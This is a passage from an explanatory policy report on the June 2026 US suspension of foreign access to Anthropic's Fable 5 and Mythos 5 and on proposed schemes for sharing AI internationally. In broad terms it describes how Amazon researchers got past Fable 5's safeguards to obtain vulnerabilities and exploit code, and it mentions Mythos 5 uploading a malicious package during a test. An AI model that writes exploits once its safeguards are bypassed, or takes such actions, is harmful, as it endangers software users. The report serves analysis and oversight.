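| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Certain US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |
| September | The public, worldwide | ENISA as well, for defensive testing |

Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers could go back to the ones they had been using a week earlier. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some of the first Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview. ENISA did not yet have access because it was still negotiating the conditions of Anthropic's offer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, lost access to the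 new models while it was evaluating them.

### How serious was the bypass?

The US government published little about its reasons. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director then reportedly told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the National Security Agency had verified the bypass.

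Officials had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had judged Mythos too risky for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model, released to the public with only safeguards blocking its dangerous abilities. After someone bypassed those safeguards, officials could not be sure at first whether the method exposed one minor ability or many serious ones.

Anthropic thought the method exposed very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company distinguished a narrow *jailbreak* (a bypass that unlocks one kind of behaviour) from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and others had tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that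 no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so if the government suspended every model that had one, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested the claim on other models, and that all eight could write the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order did not deny China anything the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

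This comparison is the strongest public evidence on either side, but Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself. It also covers only what the Amazon researchers extracted, and a hostile expert with more time might have extracted more. Anthropic's first statement described only the discovery of minor, already known flaws and did not mention the exploit code. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how severe this finding was, but it does not show that officials were wrong to want a closer look before leaving the model open to hundreds of millions of people.

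### What Anthropic changed

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks certain requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the model slightly less useful to honest users.

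The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the new classifier is unlikely to be the whole reason the department changed its mind. Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
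- It would tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the promises gave the government a better chance of finding the next problem before a release, when fixing it would not require taking a service away from anyone. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the outcome in more political terms, writing that the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

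Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners" while Fable 5 stayed off (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). This sequence makes sense if the government trusted a short list of known customers more than it trusted software to screen requests from unknown ones. Four days later Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

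Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, the June finding would score low on at least the first two. The scale could prevent another argument about whether a narrow finding justifies a recall, but only if the government agrees to use it.

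### Is an answer an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national anywhere.

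It also departed from earlier opinions on cloud services by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2009 the bureau reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in BSA 2023). A narrower opinion in 2011 found that foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers do not cause an export of the customer data stored there, though giving them controlled software still might be an export, as Learn Export Compliance explains. The bureau confirmed its 2009 reasoning in 2014. Under that reasoning, Anthropic exports nothing when someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, because that person receives an answer and not the model.

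The June letter treated access to the model as a controlled release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. But the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

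The other ground was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner anywhere.

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. The bill is some evidence of this but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

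The government's best reply is that the old opinions dealt with ordinary computing, not with a service whose output could be a working cyberweapon. If an answer contains controlled technology, the supplier does transmit that technology to the user. But this would justify controlling only those answers, and the letter controlled the whole model, including its help with contracts and homework.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped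 the suit after access returned. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The November rule on rented computing avoids the question because it requires a licence to export the chips.

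In June the government also pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers. OpenAI had not yet released the model, so the restriction delayed a service instead of interrupting one. The OpenAI case weakens some observers' suspicion that the government had singled Anthropic out. Their suspicion is understandable, because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of Claude.

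### "Trusted partners" at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At a dinner on the first evening, representatives of several members asked Lutnick about a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The partners might be countries or companies. The representatives' main argument was that allies with better cyber-defences would be more useful against China.

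President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. His argument resembles a result that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger derived for financial services, that a dominant supplier gains by committing in advance to coerce less. Macron expected progress on broadening access within weeks. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs, but it did not promise access.

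Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the same phrase as the allies, but Anthropic said the first organisations the letter covered were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption extended to their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, while Canada's cyber-defenders would have to wait.

In early July an Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, asked for strategic partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A month later the White House was preparing a voluntary framework for testing new models that would give trusted partners early access, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The Evian idea does not appear to have become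 a general scheme for allies by early December.

### ENISA's wait

Allies instead got access case by case. In September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, about three months after Anthropic had given it to selected partners. ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider said the British institute had not received 5.1 either.

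The June order explains only part of the delay. Anthropic first proposed access for ENISA in late May, about fifteen weeks before the Commission's announcement, and the order was in force for less than three of those weeks. Negotiations over what ENISA could do with the model took up much of the remaining time. But Washington's influence continued after 30 June. DigitalToday reported that Anthropic told the EU it needed government approval to provide Mythos. Anthropic also continued to coordinate Glasswing's expansion with US officials.

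OpenAI provided a comparable model much faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The EU also had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber throughout the suspension. A second supplier therefore protected Europe against losing Anthropic's models, but less securely than France had protected Tarapur, because the same Commerce Department can write to both American companies.

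The EU had some bargaining power too. Since 2 August it has been able to enforce its AI Act's duties on developers of the most capable models, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Commission has not said whether this helped in its dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic found a way to share some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without letting customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own programs. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. The announcement did not limit the service to Americans.

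This separates the benefit from the leverage more finely than hosting alone does, but the supplier still has to make sure that customers scan only software they are responsible for, because a list of unrepaired flaws is also useful to an attacker. Foreign customers still depend on the same American company, which could stop the scans as quickly as it stopped Mythos 5.

### European plans for models of their own

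The suspension gave European politicians a new reason to call for independence. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said at the summit that Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). In Britain, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the order might be the start of wider security controls on AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were concluding that they would use American technology where possible and "build around what we can't".

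There is much less evidence that the order changed spending or investment. The French bank BNP Paribas and the French AI company Mistral had started work on a European alternative to Mythos, but The Next Web attributes this to the earlier standoff over ENISA's access. Before the leaders met at Evian, the Commission had already announced plans for large AI computing centres, called gigafactories, and for laws to support European cloud and chip companies. The Commission is also preparing a secure platform with ENISA, due by the end of 2026, but it is for testing advanced models, not building them.

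In late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. This was the clearest commitment that European governments made in those weeks, and it drew them closer to the United States.

The calls for independence may still be sincere. Europe cannot build a competitor to Mythos in a few months, and it needs American chips to try. The order may have given Europe's AI companies a recent grievance to cite in support of an existing ambition, as the conditions on Symphonie did for Ariane's supporters. Budgets and contracts over the next few years will be better evidence of Europe's commitment than speeches made during the suspension. Meanwhile, a government that wants a model nobody can withdraw can download one, though it will be some months behind the best.

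### A safety recall, or access revocable at will?

The suspension can reasonably be seen as a safety recall, since it followed a specific technical finding. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, and they did so within 18 days. They are not known to have asked allied governments for anything in return. Hosting made the recall possible because Anthropic could repair every user's access at once. The general worry about these models gained some support in September, when Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a misconfigured test. That incident was unrelated to the Amazon report.

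A recall normally stops everyone from using the faulty product, but this order applied only to foreigners. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass while British government testers lost access to the model. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked and so had no need for the bypass.

The government could argue that it used export law, which reaches only foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available. That would explain the form of the order, but it would not make the service more dependable for a customer in Paris or Seoul. Anthropic's foreign customers had no notice, no published standard to meet and no exemption for allies, whereas India had about two years' notice over Tarapur. The Commerce Department also kept the power to restrict access again.

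"At will" still slightly overstates the case. The department relied on a doubtful legal theory that a court might have rejected, and the order hurt an American company and its American customers as well as foreigners. The two readings are also compatible, because officials can act on a sincere safety concern in a way that shows all foreign customers how exposed they are.

The suspension made a cut-off seem more likely to recipients deciding whether to build their own supply, but it may have made the expected loss seem smaller. Most users spent 18 days with a slightly older model. The loss was larger for companies like Legion that had built a product on the new one, and could be larger still for a cyber-defence agency, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. A longer suspension, or one that covered the older models too, would cause much larger losses than customers experienced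 in June.

Foreign users may also have benefited from Anthropic's inability to identify them. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, so American customers lost access too and had their own reasons to want the order lifted. One of them filed the first lawsuit. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, the government could suspend foreign access while Americans keep theirs, and it would face much less domestic pressure to end the suspension.

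## Proposed agreements to share AI through access

When the US government suspended foreign access to two AI models in June 2026, no treaty or general scheme entitled other governments to use them. Researchers had been designing such agreements for several years. Most would let other countries use advanced AI without giving them the best models themselves. The designs differ in what the recipient gives in return and in who can cut off access.

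### Chips, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis and colleagues, describes three ways a country that leads in AI can share it. The country can share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, training for engineers and information about methods. It can share access to finished systems through applications, an API or downloadable weights. Or it can share the proceeds by transferring part of the profits or tax revenue.

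Sharing resources protects a recipient well against a cut-off, because it keeps the chips it has received and the engineers it has trained even after a quarrel with the supplier. It also makes conversion easiest, because the recipient can use those resources to build its own model. A supplier can reduce that risk by lending computing power over the internet, but it can then also withdraw that access. Chips are of little use without engineers and data, so a donor may have to provide several resources at once.

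Access to a hosted model gives away less, and the supplier can end it at any time. Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on hospitals as easily as on AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. That promise may be hard to enforce once the profits arrive. OpenAI, for example, once capped its investors' returns, but by January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments are not very dependable donors either. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

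All of these routes could be offered without conditions on the recipient, but most designs include some. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combining money with technology transfer and training, on condition that dangerous capabilities do not spread. That condition is hardest to meet for technology transfer.

### Access in return for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a pact named after Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits, and keep chips and high-risk models from states outside the pact. Recipients could choose among subsidised access, computing capacity reserved for running models, help with adapting models to local needs, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and models.

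O'Keefe worries that a recipient might leave the pact and take the shared chips and weights with it, so sharing has to be "robust to their defection". Hosted access meets that requirement. But it doesn't protect recipients if the supplier defects, and O'Keefe mentions procedures to restrain the more powerful members but doesn't design them.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions. Governments would regulate the largest training runs at home, and an international agency would monitor them and promote access. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train the leading models together with companies. The plan relies on controlling chips because so few firms can make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each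 dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing power, or across many scattered sites.

A third model is Intelsat, the jointly owned satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Intelsat's members provided capital and paid fees in return for the service, a share of the profits, votes and technical information.

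| Design | What members get | What the leaders keep | What members give | Who can stop the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's pact | Use of models, reserved computing, cash | High-risk models | Safety regulation, export controls | The pact, by expulsion |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Advanced chips | The means of making chips | Certified regulation, inspection | Chip-exporting states |
| Belfield's allied partnership | A part in training the leading models | Leadership of the project | Eventually, their separate projects | Probably the United States |
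| A project like Intelsat | Service, profits, votes, technical information | Most of the votes, at first | Capital and fees | Depends on the voting rules |

A joint project would also have to decide where to run the model. It could serve all members through an API, or place copies with licensed bodies in each member state, such as national laboratories. A laboratory with its own copy could keep using the model if API access were cut off, but each additional copy would increase the risk of theft. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of a leak in any year, a project with 20 sites would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one leak that year.

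### Does sharing calm a race?

Self-interest might lead a government to offer to share AI with a rival. A rival that expects part of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing the race to develop AI, and so has less reason to skip safety tests to win it. Dennis and colleagues make this argument, but they also warn, based on a mathematical model, that sharing technology could draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

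The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has two states competing to be first to use a powerful technology successfully. Their knowledge of it grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, or deploy either a weaker version that it understands well or a stronger one that it understands less. The stronger version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for each side in a disaster, and −e for losing, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures *enmity*, or how bad each state would find the other's victory.

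The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified case, in which the leader is about to win. A laggard that waits gets −e. If it deploys, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise fails harmlessly and loses. Its expected payoff is −d − (1 − w − d)e, which is better than waiting when

e(w + d) > d.

Suppose the laggard's best technology has a 9 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard then deploys it if e is above 0.55. If the laggard catches up, it understands the same technology better, so the risk of disaster falls to, say, 1 per cent and the chance of winning rises to 19 per cent. A state also loses less by waiting when neither is ahead, so the paper's condition for two level states is that e(w + d) exceeds twice the smaller risk, which here means e must be above 0.1.

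| Enmity (e) | If the laggard is behind | If it has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | It waits | It deploys, with a 1 per cent risk of disaster |
| 0.7 | It deploys, with an 11 per cent risk of disaster | It deploys, with a 1 per cent risk of disaster |

Sharing technology with a moderately hostile laggard therefore creates a risk, but sharing it with a very hostile and fairly capable one can reduce the risk, because that laggard was going to gamble anyway. The warning from Dennis and colleagues applies only to the moderately hostile laggard.

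A small transfer may be worse than either a large one or none. A laggard whose technology had only a 1 per cent chance of winning would deploy it only if the laggard's hostility, e, were above 0.92. A little help that raised that chance to 9 per cent, without making the technology safer, would tempt a much less hostile state to deploy.

Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with an e of 0.3, both states can hold back from deploying the strongest version if its risk of disaster is above about 20 per cent, but they always deploy it if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though a much larger improvement would make it less likely. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading the model as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They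 suggest that reducing enmity may work better, which in their model never makes a disaster more likely.

### Paying a rival to stay out

Giving money seems to share benefits without transferring leverage, because it makes losing the race less harmful to the laggard but doesn't improve its technology. A government could spend the money on chips, but a supplier that controls chip exports can limit that. Hosted access has nearly the same advantage if the supplier can block dangerous answers.

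However, the promise only works if the rival believes it. Suppose a share of the winner's gains would be worth 0.2 to the laggard with an e of 0.7. If the laggard believes the winner will share with probability q, its expected harm from losing is 0.7 − 0.2q, which is below the threshold of 0.55 only if q is more than 0.75. If it thinks the promise has only a 50% chance of being kept, it will gamble as before.

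*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why a country promised access to AI might doubt the promise. In its model, a leader and a laggard both do research, and one of them will eventually make a breakthrough that decides the race. The leader can persuade the laggard to hold back by sharing one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them then stays the same, so the leader knows that the laggard could resume the race if the sharing stopped.

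Payments, by contrast, leave the laggard further behind every year, because it does no research and learns nothing. Eventually it is too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will want to start racing shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and will stop paying even earlier. Because both can reason backwards in this way, they may never make a deal.

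Payments work for some parameter values in the model, especially if discoveries come slowly. When ordinary advances come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is a long way off, payments fail where sharing technology would succeed. Ordinary advances in AI are certainly coming quickly in 2026, but it is much less certain that the decisive breakthrough is a long way off.

Stafford and Trager mention API access in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard, but they do not model it. Access should work much like a payment, since the laggard uses the technology without learning how to build it. Distillation complicates this. It breaks the supplier's terms, but it also keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise.

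In one of the model's examples, the laggard refuses a deal if it is one step behind and the leader refuses if the laggard is three or more steps behind, so they agree only when the gap is two steps. A leader bargaining this way has no reason to offer anything to poorer countries that could never compete, and it gives the countries in between a reason to speed up their own AI programmes to get an offer. In other cases, the leader will share however wide the gap is, because accidents in the laggard's research would also harm the leader.

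### Does access deepen dependence?

A country that joins a sharing scheme can end up more exposed than before. As its hospitals and ministries reorganise their work around a hosted model, it stands to lose more if access is cut off. If nobody at home learns to build or run such systems, supplying its own remains as expensive as ever. Dennis and colleagues accept that a supplier that broke its promise could leave recipients more vulnerable than if they had never relied on it. A supplier's conditions can also increase a recipient's exposure, for example by forbidding it to develop a competing model or requiring it to use one company's cloud.

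Access alone may not bring much benefit either. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were already falling quickly, but lower prices would not fix shortages of electricity or engineers.

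Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that the leading powers want to fix this. They expect sharing to become another tool in the rivalry between the United States and China, much as foreign aid has been. They point to global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't receive the resulting products.

Advice written for the US government supports their suspicion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended promoting access to AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", so that recipients would not build the capacity themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised using chips as leverage to make deals with countries that could side with either power.

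The critics are right about the motive, but that alone is no reason for recipients to refuse. A supplier that gains from sharing has a reason to continue, and pure charity has a poor record, as the aid figures show. A recipient should worry more about what happens when the supplier's interests change. Wiaterek and Snoeij themselves look to bargaining power for a solution, suggesting that India, as a huge market for AI companies, could demand the means to build advanced systems as well as the right to use them.

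### Binding the supplier

More recent proposals assume that Washington will treat some allies better than others. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts broad access to ordinary models and selective access to the best ones, with stronger assurances of continued service for some partners. An assurance is worth more if breaking it would be difficult or would damage the provider, and there are at least five ways to achieve this.

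The simplest way to strengthen a promise of continued service is to have several suppliers. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends a range of import deals, backed by domestic models somewhat less capable than the best. If each of two suppliers has a 6 per cent chance of cutting off a recipient in a given year, and the two are independent, the chance that both do so is 0.36 per cent. But if both are American companies, one order from the US government could stop them at once, and the risk of losing both would be near 6 per cent.

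Most truly independent second sources are now Chinese open-weight models. ORF Middle East considers them good enough for most business work. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, adds that countries may still want assured access to the best models for a few demanding tasks. The conversion risk is that when one supplier refuses a recipient for good reason, the recipient can turn to another, so the threat of a cut-off deters less.

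Leicht also advises governments to sign contracts with AI companies instead of treaties with Washington. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he proposes that they trade data centres for *commercial access parity*, under which any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the partner country. A company with a lot to lose abroad would have reason to resist a cut-off. But parity would have done little for foreign users in June 2026, when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too. The company would have kept its promise even though its customers had no access to the model. If the US government had found a way to suspend only foreigners, a contract would not have entitled the company to ignore the order.

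A supplier could instead leave a copy of the model's weights with a third party, which would release it to the recipient if a specified event occurred. Software companies already do this with source code, in case they go bankrupt. The copy would have to be outside the supplier's country from the start, or that country's government could block the release. The supplier would also have to deposit the weights of every new model, and the recipient would need chips to run them.

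Having a third party release the model's weights if service is cut off protects best against a long cut-off, but much depends on how long the third party must wait. A 60-day wait would not cover an 18-day suspension like the one in June, while a ten-day wait could have given a recipient Mythos 5 in the middle of a safety investigation. Release is also the most complete form of conversion, and a recipient that wanted the weights might provoke the cut-off on purpose. It would be safer for the third party to run the model and sell its answers, in an arrangement similar to the IAEA's fuel bank.

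The model could also be hosted in the recipient's country, on chips that keep the weights encrypted and run only approved software. The recipient would no longer depend on a foreign data centre, but it may still need digital keys from the supplier. If the hardware needs a new key every month, the supplier can end the service by not sending one. If the key never expires, the recipient has a strong assurance of continued access, but the supplier cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

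The conversion risk resembles that of a sealed centrifuge, except that a thief who extracts the weights has the whole product rather than just a machine to study. The host would have years to try. O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows how well protections built into chips would hold up against a well-resourced adversary. Suppliers also worry about the chips themselves. CNAS supports secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

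Joint ownership gives recipients a say in whether supply continues and on what terms, though how much depends on the voting rules. Forethought says that Intelsat's American member began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could block anything, but needed another 12.5 per cent for important decisions. If an AI project applied that rule to suspending a member, countries with more than 27.4 per cent of the votes could prevent a suspension. Intelsat's European founders together had about 31 per cent. For some decisions, though, the extra requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Under that rule, Europe could have delayed a suspension by two months but not stopped it.

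Votes also give members little protection if the computers are all in one country, as Iran found with its shares in Eurodif. Forethought's January 2026 proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would therefore distribute control over the computers and weights among the members, although the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. It would also give the project a monopoly on developing AGI. That might prevent a dangerous race, but members could not turn to a second supplier or develop AGI themselves, so they would have only their votes and their share of control to protect them.

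The conversion risk in joint ownership comes from what the owners learn. Intelsat's members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. Equivalent access for AI would include training methods, which are much of what a member would need to build a rival model. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable.

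Finally, a supplier could pledge something of value and forfeit it if it broke its promise. Suppose a cut-off would cost the recipient 100. A deposit of 100 with a neutral bank would compensate the recipient in full, and would deter the supplier unless it stood to gain more than 100 from the cut-off. A deposit adds less conversion risk than the other devices because the recipient gets money rather than technology. But someone has to decide whether a cut-off was justified, and Patell and Guest's warning about penalties applies strongly here. If AI makes the supplier vastly richer, a deposit that looked large when the agreement was signed may also no longer matter to it.

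Data centres abroad can serve as a pledge that grows with the industry. If American companies come to rely on computing power in a partner country, that country can threaten to disconnect it. Carrying out the threat might also leave the country with many advanced chips, so such a pledge has a much greater conversion risk than money. A few allies already have similar leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Most countries that would benefit from a sharing agreement have nothing comparable.

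### Building a model together

Some researchers think that recipients should pool their resources instead of asking for better promises. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), countries that adopt American or Chinese AI expose themselves to exploitation, while those that hold back may fall behind economically and militarily. As a third option, a memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies combine their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models. A small group would start, sharing costs, access and the main decisions, and others could join later.

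The cost would be very high. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars and a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, close to the full capacity of the United Arab Emirates' four nuclear reactors. The partners would also remain exposed to American export controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that these controls cover some chip-making equipment made abroad with American technology.

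Leicht was among those who doubted that countries needed leading models of their own. But in the June 2026 essay *The Moonshot*, Leicht concluded that evidence keeps mounting for the worst case, in which the best models are as important and the United States is as unreliable as feared.

Governments would also find it hard to stay together. The Freeman Spogli Institute warns that Washington might see an independent group as a challenge to its security and offer individual members separate deals to break it up. In some cases in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. If Washington reasons the same way, its offers might give members better terms of access even if their joint project never produced a leading model.
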